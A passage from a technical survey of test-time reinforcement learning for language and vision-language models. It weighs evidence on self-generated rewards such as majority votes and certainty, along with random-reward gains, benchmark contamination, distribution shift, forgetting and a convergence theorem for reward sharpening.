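An operator could also keep the original weights and take a majority vote. Zuo and colleagues report that on every benchmark they compared, a single attempt by the adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a vote among 64 attempts by the original model. Voting with the adapted model improved accuracy further. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above the original model's accuracy with a vote among 16 attempts (maj@16). Recomputed labels and learning across questions could both contribute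 to the adapted models' advantage over voting.

The advantage may be smaller for instruction-tuned models. Haoyu Wang and colleagues tracked the MATH-500 problems that the initial vote answered correctly. During adaptation, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered about 90% of them and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered nearly all. Both models also solved some problems that the vote missed. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving in one attempt the answers that a vote would have found.

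Adaptation takes far more compute than voting. On AIME, TTRL draws 5,120 responses per problem, compared with 64 for one vote. The table applies the earlier calculation to other settings, assuming each pass covers every question.

| Run | Questions × answers × passes | Responses for adaptation | Responses for one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, original | 30 × 64 × 80 | 153,600 | 1,920 |
| MATH-500, original | 500 × 64 × 10 | 320,000 | 32,000 |
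| AIME, re-run | 30 × 32 × 240 | 230,400 | 960 |
| MATH-500, re-run | 500 × 32 × 40 | 640,000 | 16,000 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics, re-run | 1,351 × 32 × 80 | 3,458,560 | 43,232 |

These counts exclude the weight updates and the sampling needed to score the model. At the limit of 3,072 tokens per response, the original AIME run could generate up to 472 million tokens. For a long-reasoning model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the same number of responses could reach 5 billion tokens.

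Both groups used eight data-centre GPUs. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100s and generated about 307,000 responses (1,024 per step for 300 steps), twice as many as TTRL draws on AIME.

Drawing 80 times as many samples for the vote wouldn't make up the difference, since voting accuracy levels off once the leading answer is clear. For the school with 30 problems and no deadline, several more correct answers might justify half a day on eight GPUs. For a single question, a vote is the obvious choice. The extra compute is easier to justify if the adapted model will also answer many later questions and its gains carry over to them.

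### Compared with gold labels

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test questions with gold labels to get an upper bound for TTRL. TTRL's accuracy curve came close to that of the labelled run, but they compared the two on only one model and one benchmark, where the model's votes are fairly accurate.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on several datasets, using either agreement rewards or gold labels on each, and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME competitions, agreement rewards matched the peak accuracy of gold labels. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy with agreement rewards reached about 75% of the final accuracy with gold labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while accuracy with gold labels kept improving.

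These comparisons only support the conclusion that majority votes are nearly as informative as true answers if less informative rewards do clearly worse, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B many of them don't. Shao and colleagues trained this model, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps on a separate set of problems, changing only the reward between runs.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
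| Gold labels | 29.1 |
| Majority label from the original model | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority label | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a 1 | 21.4 |
| Any response that puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from gold labels, and rewarding agreement with the majority label added only 5.7 points more. A large MATH-500 gain for this model is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the pseudo-labels about which answers are correct.

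Random rewards explain less of the AIME results. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for gold labels. TTRL raised it by 27.3 points, but TTRL trained on the AIME problems themselves. On AIME 2025, gold labels did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Why a random reward can help

If rewards are random, correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to be reinforced, so the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues show that GRPO's clipping makes it nonzero. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the response was sampled, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but allows updates that bring it back.

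With the usual band of 20%, clipping pulls a token with a probability of 0.02 back down when it passes 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper edge of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never reverses a rise, though it can still reverse a fall. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run it. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for responses without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on average, though some runs improved by chance.

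Other models lack this useful habit. Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse under most of the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran the public TTRL code on ten base and instruction-tuned models. The Qwen models improved strongly, but most of the others often didn't improve. The 2026 revision of their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, concludes that large gains on Qwen models don't necessarily reflect better capabilities.

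Zuo and colleagues responded by adding more model families to their revised paper, in which TTRL raises Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. Haoyu Wang and colleagues independently got a similar gain for that model, from 40.3% to 57.4%. Shao and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for each new model, which may explain their weaker results. TTRL can help models outside the Qwen family, but it seems less dependable there, since the Llama model collapsed twice in the re-runs.

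### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains on Qwen, which is that the models had already seen many of the test questions. To test this, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
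| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when it saw only 60% of each problem's text, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Three of the four benchmarks in TTRL's main results are therefore partly contaminated for the Qwen2.5 models. An agreement reward could raise accuracy on these benchmarks by making memorised answers more likely, which wouldn't help on new questions.

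To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps of calculation and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. Correct rewards steadily improved its results on another 300. Random rewards and wrong majority labels gave at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding incorrect answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

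The experiment is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach new mathematics, but weaker evidence about TTRL. The wrong-label reward used only incorrect majority answers, while TTRL also rewards correct ones. The problems are also long calculations with decimal answers, unlike competition problems, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses.

Memorised answers alone don't explain all the evidence. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which requires knowing a method as well as remembering an answer. The clipping and contamination explanations could also both be true, because clipping could strengthen existing behaviour, which might be writing code on one problem and recalling an answer on another.

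*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends random-reward experiments by pointing out that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses contamination of the training problems, but not of the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This suggests that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then reinforce.

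*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. It lists clipping, contamination and the model's general strength as competing explanations, and notes that the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The most useful evidence on TTRL comes from cases where memorisation is unlikely. Llama-3.1-8B could complete the text of hardly any MATH-500 problems and no AMC problems, yet with TTRL its instruction-tuned version gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.0 on AMC. The AIME 2025 problems were published after the models in the re-runs were released. On these problems, TTRL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 11.3 points and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct by 7.2, or about three and two problems out of 30. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than one point, and the other two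 models collapsed.

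## Kinds of distribution shift and what has been tested under each

The AIME 2025 problems were new to the models in the re-runs, but they had the same format, topics and type of answer as problems from earlier years. To test whether test-time adaptation copes with distribution shift, researchers have to change more than the questions, because new questions can come from the same distribution.

### What can change

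Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct answer. Their joint distribution has two factors, how often each input occurs and which answer is correct for it:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

Maharana and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a model trained on textbook English receives questions in dialect. In concept shift, the same inputs occur but their correct answers change. The inputs or the correct answers can also change over time, suddenly or gradually, and earlier conditions may return.

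A self-generated reward depends only on the model's output distribution, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so it may change when the inputs do. Suppose 50 of 64 attempts usually agree on a question in standard English, but only 20 agree when the question is in dialect. The lower agreement suggests that the inputs have shifted, though the questions may simply be harder. Agreement may also stay high after a shift, because a model can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier *Tent* experiment, a classifier trained on handwritten digits and adapted to house numbers became more certain while making more errors.

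If only the correct answer changes, the input and the model's output distribution stay the same, so no agreement or certainty score can reveal the change.

An operator could detect changes in the inputs by tracking the average vote share from week to week. But training raises vote share, which could hide a drop caused by new inputs. Scoring the new inputs with a frozen copy of the original model would separate the two effects.

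### A fact that changed after training

Suppose a company replaced its chief executive after the model's training data ended. A user asks who runs the company, and all 64 of the model's attempts name the previous chief executive. Every attempt gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the question produces no update. The vote share of 100% doesn't reveal the error either, since it normally suggests a stable label. A certainty reward would probably be high too, and with GRPO it would favour the responses that give the outdated name most confidently.

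The agreement reward can do harm if the model has seen a few early reports of the change. Suppose 4 of the 64 attempts give the new name and the other 60 give the old one. GRPO applied to all 64 gives each outdated answer an advantage of +0.26 and each correct answer −3.87, so training suppresses the correct answer.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested changes like this, but with true answers as the training signal. It compared four Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed between snapshots and facts that had not. It then trained Qwen3-8B on 500 changed facts per interval and scored the model's answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

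GRPO with gold labels averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model across the three intervals, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second. These gains are modest for a method that uses the correct answers. One likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produces, so the model learns nothing from questions where none of its attempts gives the new fact.

Another method in the comparison trained on the new facts while using the model's previous version as a teacher, which pulled the model towards its earlier answers. Its F1 on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers attribute the drop to new facts combining with the model's old beliefs and corrupting facts that should have stayed the same. The result suggests that a model's earlier outputs can be a poor guide when facts change, although this method did not use a self-generated reward.

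### Is a new mathematics benchmark a shift?

Zuo and colleagues describe TTRL as a way to improve performance on "distribution-shifted inputs", but some of their experiments fit this description poorly. The Qwen2.5-Math models were trained heavily on mathematics, and Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. For that model, MATH-500 is closer to familiar material than to a new distribution.

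AIME represents a mild covariate shift because its problems are harder than most competition problems, but the rules for what counts as correct are the same. GPQA also differs in subject, and TTRL's gains on it were small. The change of subject may not be the reason, since GPQA is also multiple-choice.

The clearest shift in some of these experiments may come from the prompt, since the Qwen2.5 base models do worse with the official chat template. If TTRL teaches these models to finish their answers in the requested format, it corrects a mismatch between training and use.

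Zuo and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to other questions. They adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to one benchmark at a time and tested each adapted model on the others, using greedy decoding. They report substantial improvements on all the benchmarks, call the setting "out-of-distribution", and conclude that TTRL doesn't rely on overfitting.

The result is good evidence against the simplest form of overfitting, in which the model only learns answers to its training questions, but weak evidence of adaptation to a new distribution. "Transfer to related benchmarks" would be a more accurate description, because AIME, AMC and MATH-500 all consist of competition problems and differ more in difficulty than in type of task. General changes in how the model responds would also carry over between them. A gain on a related benchmark doesn't require informative rewards either, since random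 rewards on a separate training set also raised this model's MATH-500 score.

### Specialised subjects without a reward

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, tested clearer changes of subject with a method called TLM. TLM doesn't reward answers. It trains the model to predict the text of the incoming questions by lowering their perplexity:

$$P(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

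A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Given a question about crop diseases, TLM updates the model to make the wording of that question more probable, without sampling or scoring an answer during the update.

It isn't obvious why this would improve the answers. Hu and colleagues approximate the effect of one small step on the correct answer $y$:

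$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The step makes the correct answer more probable if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. Sun and colleagues derived a similar condition for predicting rotations. Hu and colleagues tested 400 batches of questions with known answers, and the inner product was positive in 98.75% of them. An operator who doesn't have the correct answers couldn't run this check.

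TLM trains only on questions with a perplexity above $e^3$, or about 20, and gives more weight to those with higher perplexity. It also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ROUGE-Lsum, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. In the online version, the model answers questions as they arrive and updates once every 100 questions.

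| Subject | Original model | Tent | TLM | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.0778 | 0.3212 | 0.2787 |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.0067 | 0.1319 | 0.1579 |
| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.0105 | 0.2372 | 0.1340 |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.0372 | 0.3242 | 0.2455 |

TLM improved scores in all four subjects, but the online version kept little of the gain in medicine and finance. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialised subjects, but their own results contradict this. For example, Llama-2-13B-chat's score in finance rose from 0.2382 to 0.2760, or about 16%.

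ROUGE-Lsum is also a weak test of knowledge. A medical answer can share most of its wording with the reference and still give the wrong dose, so learning a field's vocabulary and style could raise the score without making the advice more accurate. Hu and colleagues scored their reasoning tests on exact answers, and the gains varied widely. On GSM8K, TLM raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 77.6% to 91.0% but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 83.8% to 84.2%. The questions contain no solutions, so Llama's large gain is unlikely to come from learning new arithmetic.

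The poor results for *Tent* suggest that lowering token entropy can badly damage long answers in specialised subjects. They don't directly test RENT or EM-RL, because those methods use certainty as a reward for sampled answers, while *Tent* changes the weights to lower entropy directly. On GSM8K, *Tent* barely changed the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was 75.8% with *Tent* and 76.1% without it.

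TLM doesn't compare answers, so it avoids some of the difficulties that voting has with multiple-choice questions and code. Input perplexity is also a more direct sign of unfamiliar text than vote share. But TLM can't detect a changed answer either. When the company's chief executive changes, a question about who holds the job keeps the same wording and therefore the same perplexity.

### Sketches, cartoons and satellite images

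Image benchmarks offer more clearly defined shifts. In *TTRV*, Singh, Marjit and colleagues (2025) adapted vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They drew 20 unlabelled test items from each of 16 datasets and updated the model on those. Each answer's main reward is its share of the votes, as in EMPO. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after adaptation for five of the recognition datasets.

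| Dataset | Images | InternVL3-2B | InternVL2.5-4B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary photographs | 56.0 → 98.3 | 93.3 → 97.1 | 79.5 → 99.3 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons and other renditions | 66.0 → 96.9 | 79.5 → 88.2 | 59.3 → 96.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 62.2 → 94.7 | 65.5 → 92.0 | 54.5 → 95.0 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that mislead classifiers | 67.9 → 96.3 | 90.7 → 96.0 | 57.0 → 96.9 |
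| Resisc45 | satellite images | 72.3 → 90.1 | 23.4 → 13.3 | 83.6 → 93.8 |

The gains under shift are large, but so are some of the gains on ordinary photographs. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. InternVL3-8B scored 59.3% on ImageNet-R before adaptation, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, scored 96.5% without it. InternVL3-8B had only four labels to choose from, so its low scores may partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

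Singh and colleagues doubt that the model adapts much to the new distribution. InternVL2.5-4B reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R when the adaptation images came from only 4 of the 200 classes, and 88.2% when they came from all 200. Adapting on a single image still raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 85.0%. They suggest that adaptation recovers abilities the model learned in pretraining and partly lost during instruction tuning. Random rewards lowered accuracy to 78.0%, so the gain seems to depend on the reward.

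Adaptation also lowered some scores. InternVL2.5-4B lost 10 points on satellite images, and InternVL3-2B fell from 17.0% to 11.1% on MME, a set of questions about images. Singh and colleagues attribute the satellite drop to the model's low starting accuracy or to instability in GRPO.

Singh and colleagues' reward includes a second term that penalises high entropy among the sampled answers. They report that adding it raises InternVL2.5-4B's accuracy on diagram questions from 53.1% to 61.1%. But the term is the same for every answer to a given question, so GRPO should remove it when it subtracts the group's mean. The improvement may therefore come from variation between runs or from a difference between the code and the published formula.

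### The same images without answer options

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) removed the four options. Its prompt asks for a short name for the main object, and an answer counts only if it matches the dataset's class name. Each model was adapted to 500 unlabelled images from a dataset and tested on other images from the same dataset. In one comparison, the reward also included a judge trained on labelled data.

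The table gives greedy accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of ordinary photographs, and DomainNet contains clip art and paintings.

| Model | Images | No adaptation | TTRV | TTRL | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet-A | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| | ImageNet-R | 40.4 | 30.0 | 39.0 | 58.6 |
| | ImageNet-V2 | 44.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 52.9 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.5 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 55.1 |
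| | DomainNet clip art | 74.3 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 83.4 |
| | DomainNet paintings | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | ImageNet-A | 11.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| | ImageNet-R | 27.8 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 37.2 |
| | ImageNet-V2 | 30.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 | 36.4 |
| | ImageNet-Sketch | 34.4 | 26.5 | 29.6 | 39.1 |
| | DomainNet clip art | 57.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
| | DomainNet paintings | 52.5 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 67.0 |

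TTRV's reward lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases and TTRL's in 9. Both also lowered it on ImageNet-V2, which Singh and colleagues treat as one of the original test sets, not as a shift, so unfamiliar images can't explain all the losses. TTRV had raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.6% to 97.2% with four answer options. The models and the number of adaptation images differ between the studies, but the contrast suggests the answer format matters at least as much as the shift.

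The vote can reward a wrong answer. For a picture of a hummingbird, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "bird" in 21 of 32 attempts and "hummingbird" in 4. If the other seven answers all differ, a reward based on vote share gives each "bird" an advantage of +0.72 and each "hummingbird" an advantage of −1.16. After adaptation with TTRV, all 32 attempts gave "bird". The share of ImageNet-A test questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell from 61.5% to 36.6%.

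"Bird" is correct but too general to match the class name. Different attempts are often most likely to produce the same answer when it is a general word, so rewarding agreement can make a model less specific. How much this matters depends on the user, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to identify a mushroom.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's judge uses the same vision-language model with an added LoRA module. They trained the recognition judge on labelled ImageNet photographs to say whether a proposed answer is correct. For an answer $a$, it calculates the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", $s(a)$, and the software combines this with the vote share $f(a)$:

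$$z(a) = s(a) + w \log f(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{z(b)}}$$

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and $w$ is 1 for recognition. "Hummingbird" then gets a higher reward than "bird" if the judge puts its odds of being correct at more than 5.25 (21/4) times those of "bird". After training with this reward, the model answered "hummingbird" in all 32 attempts. The adapted model can answer without the judge.

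Training with the judge gave the best result on all six recognition datasets for both models. It also did best on eight benchmarks of questions about images, including four that weren't in the judge's training data. TTRV's agreement reward had mixed results on these benchmarks. On questions about book covers, TTRV raised Qwen from 52.1% to 64.5%, and the judge raised it to 74.0%. On photographs taken by blind people, TTRV lowered InternVL from 25.8% to 10.2%, while the judge raised it to 30.3%.

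The judge learned from gold labels, so its reward isn't self-generated. Because the labels came from other datasets, the method suits an operator who has, for example, labelled photographs but needs the model to work on sketches. That operator could instead fine-tune the model on the labelled photographs. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki compared the two approaches with Qwen on six datasets. Adaptation with the judge did better on five, including ImageNet-R (58.6% vs. 50.3%), and fine-tuning did slightly better on the book covers (75.4% vs. 74.0%).

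The judge can also choose among the original model's answers without any weight update. With 32 attempts per image, this gave Qwen an average recognition accuracy of 61.0%, the same as a vote by the adapted model. For InternVL, the judge's choices were slightly more accurate than the adapted model's vote, at 45.1% compared with 43.8%. The main benefit of adaptation for recognition is that the adapted model no longer needs 32 attempts and a judge for every image. On the image questions, however, adaptation added an average of 5.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for InternVL.

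Adaptation with the judge worked better with more questions. On the book covers, training with 20 questions left Qwen's accuracy with voting at 51.9%, below the original 52.6%. Accuracy reached 55.9% with 100 questions and 74.3% with 500. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki shuffled the judge's scores among the answers to each question, accuracy fell to 51.8%, so the gain depended on which answers the judge scored highly.

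### Streams of changing questions

In the experiments described so far, each model adapted to one dataset under constant conditions. In July 2026, Maharana and colleagues criticised TTRL and related methods for assuming a single fixed domain. A deployed model might receive mathematics problems, then requests for code, then questions about science, with no signal that the subject has changed. Zuo and colleagues adapted their models separately to each benchmark, so their results can't show how errors build up over such a sequence.

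Adaptation can eventually make an image classifier worse than leaving it unadapted. In a standard test, a classifier receives small pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, one after another, and its weights are never reset. Without adaptation, its average error is 43.5%. *Tent* cuts this to 20.7% in one round, but Maharana and colleagues report that its error can exceed 50% after ten rounds, which an evaluation of only the first round would miss.

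Some methods avoid this decline by regularly resetting a random subset of the weights to their original values. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text. It keeps two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The student trains on the teacher's predictions as pseudo-labels, and the teacher then takes on part of the student's changes. When the teacher is uncertain, the method runs it several times with different parts switched off and discards predictions that vary too much between runs.

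The method also measures how far the meaning of incoming text has shifted from earlier text, and it moves the teacher's weights closer to the student's when the shift is larger. Liu and colleagues tested it on sequences of domains in question answering, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. They report that the other methods got worse as the domains changed, while theirs was more stable and more accurate. Unlike TTRL, it trains on predicted labels and does not sample and reward reasoned answers. Because it measures change in the inputs, it would miss a fact that changed while the question stayed the same.

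Self-generated feedback can also lower performance on a stream of tasks when the weights stay fixed. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use such feedback to revise their prompts, memories or skills. With GPT-5.4, one method that revises the prompt raised the average score from 45.8% to 47.1% when each of six benchmarks had its own agent, but lowered it to 42.4% when a single agent received all the tasks in mixed order. A method that retrieves stored memories did best with the mixed order, reaching 50.4%.

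### Measuring what the model forgets

A model that adapts to a new subject may get worse at an earlier one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this with backward transfer. Backward transfer is the model's accuracy on a task at the end of the task sequence minus its accuracy just after training on that task, averaged over all tasks except the last.

Suppose a model adapts to mathematics, then biology, then law. It scores 70% in mathematics and 50% in biology just after adapting to each, but 62% and 48% after adapting to law. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, −8 and −2, or −5 points. This measure misses abilities that were never part of the sequence, so it would still be −5 if the model had also lost its ability to write code. Maharana and colleagues stress this kind of loss because an operator usually chooses a model for its general abilities.

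*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained Qwen3-8B on software tool use, company finance questions and biology, in that order. A method that rewrites the prompt improved quickly on the finance questions, then lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. The method that uses the model's previous version as a teacher finished at or above its starting accuracy on all three subjects, although it did badly on changed Wikipedia facts. Staying close to the earlier model helps preserve old skills but hinders learning when the old answers are wrong. The KL penalty in GRPO probably involves a similar trade-off.

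They also trained the model year by year on company filings from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether the share price would rise in the following 30 days. Although GRPO used the true outcomes as labels, accuracy fell for both past and future years. Filings are weak predictors of the next month's price, so the reward was very noisy. The untrained model was right about half the time, so pseudo-labels from its votes would probably have been little better than chance.

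Hu and colleagues adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their specialised subjects with TLM, then tested the adapted models on GSM8K to check for forgetting. Training only the added LoRA matrices preserved more of the original ability than updating all the weights. There is also some evidence against forgetting with TTRL, since models adapted on one mathematics benchmark improved on the others, but this covers only skills close to the ones the models were practising.

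## The argument that self-generated rewards only strengthen existing preferences

Neither an agreement reward nor a certainty reward brings in any outside information about which answer is right. He and colleagues argue that all such rewards therefore do the same thing, which is sharpening, or moving probability towards answers the model already favoured. The term comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. For the agreement reward, the argument has five steps:

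1. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor.
2. A real update moves the model part of the way towards that result.
3. The same answer wins the vote at every update.
4. Repeated updates therefore move nearly all the probability to the initial majority answer.
5. Training helps on questions where that answer is right and does harm where it is wrong.

### What a full update does to the odds

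The argument starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

If the reward stays fixed, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

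Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under an agreement reward, the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has a total probability of $p$ before the update and $p^*$ after it, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

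Suppose a model answers 12 with probability 0.40, 7 with probability 0.35, and something else with probability 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, each full update multiplies the odds of 12 by about 2.72.

| Full updates | Odds of 12 | Share of 12 | Share of 7 | Share of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
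| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the right answer is 7, its share drops from 0.35 to 0.04. The update also doesn't change the relative probability of any two solutions ending in 12, so it doesn't favour a sound solution over one that reached 12 by luck.

The table assumes that the current model becomes the new reference before each update. An ordinary KL penalty keeps the original model as the reference, and with $\beta = 1$ the share of 12 would never exceed 0.64. With a realistic penalty, such as DeepSeekMath's $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is about 72 billion, so even a fixed reference would allow near-certainty. He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default training, so $\beta$ in their theory doesn't correspond to a setting in most of their experiments.

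### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens when the model samples answers, takes a vote, makes one update and repeats. It has two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the same answer wins every vote.
- **Effective learning:** the probability of that answer rises at every update.

The conclusion is that the majority answer's probability converges geometrically to 1, so the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update, stated as $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the model always gives its initial majority answer, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original relative probabilities.

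A rising probability isn't enough to prove this. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875 rises every time but never gets past 0.5. The proof in the appendix therefore uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. If update $k$ covers a fraction $\eta_k$, then

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\left(p^*_{k+1} - p_k\right), \qquad \eta_k \ge \eta_{\min} > 0$$

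Writing $\alpha$ for $e^{1/\beta}$, the remaining probability changes as

$$1 - p_{k+1} = (1 - p_k)\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha - 1)\,p_k}{1 + (\alpha - 1)\,p_k}\right)$$

As $p_k$ approaches 1, the factor in the large brackets approaches $1 - \eta_k(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. This limit equals the stated $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every update reaches the optimum. With such updates and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.37, but the remaining probability in the table above is multiplied by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the limit is 0.94, and it takes about 35 updates to cut the remaining probability to a tenth of its value.

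The appendix also wrongly treats the limiting factor as an upper bound, although the 0.59 is already above it. The majority share only rises, so the factor can't exceed the formula's value at the starting share and $\eta_{\min}$. That value is below 1, so convergence is still geometric, but it can be slow at first if the majority answer starts with a small share.

### Do the assumptions hold for a single question?

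He et al. tested the assumptions by training separately on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 sampled answers per vote. The majority answers started with shares of 7% to 15%. Their shares rose at each of the first ten updates and reached at least 98.5% after 50, and the winning answer never changed.

Stability is much easier to achieve with a vote over 1,024 samples than with the 64 used in TTRL or the 8 used in most of He and colleagues' own runs. He and colleagues argue that a large vote picks the model's most probable answer, which the reward then makes even more probable. But an answer that is almost as probable can still win a vote over 64 samples fairly often, and a few such wins early in training could permanently make it the most probable answer.

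Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analysed this race between close answers. In a simulated example with votes of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. They also trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions until one option reached a probability of 95%. Most of these runs trained on one question at a time. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

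The experiments showed another way the leading option can lose. All ten options depend on the same weights, so an update that makes an unpopular option less probable can also lower the leader's probability more than the runner-up's, and the runner-up can then overtake it even without luck in the votes. However, when Hwang and colleagues kept training on some groups of questions for 300 steps, the model settled on an answer to 1,792 questions and changed none of those answers afterwards. This supports the theorem's account of late training, but the winner isn't always the option that led at the start.

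### The extension to certainty rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to several certainty rewards and to EMPO, which rewards each answer with its share of the votes. They rely on the condition that a more probable response gets a higher reward. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, a full update gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

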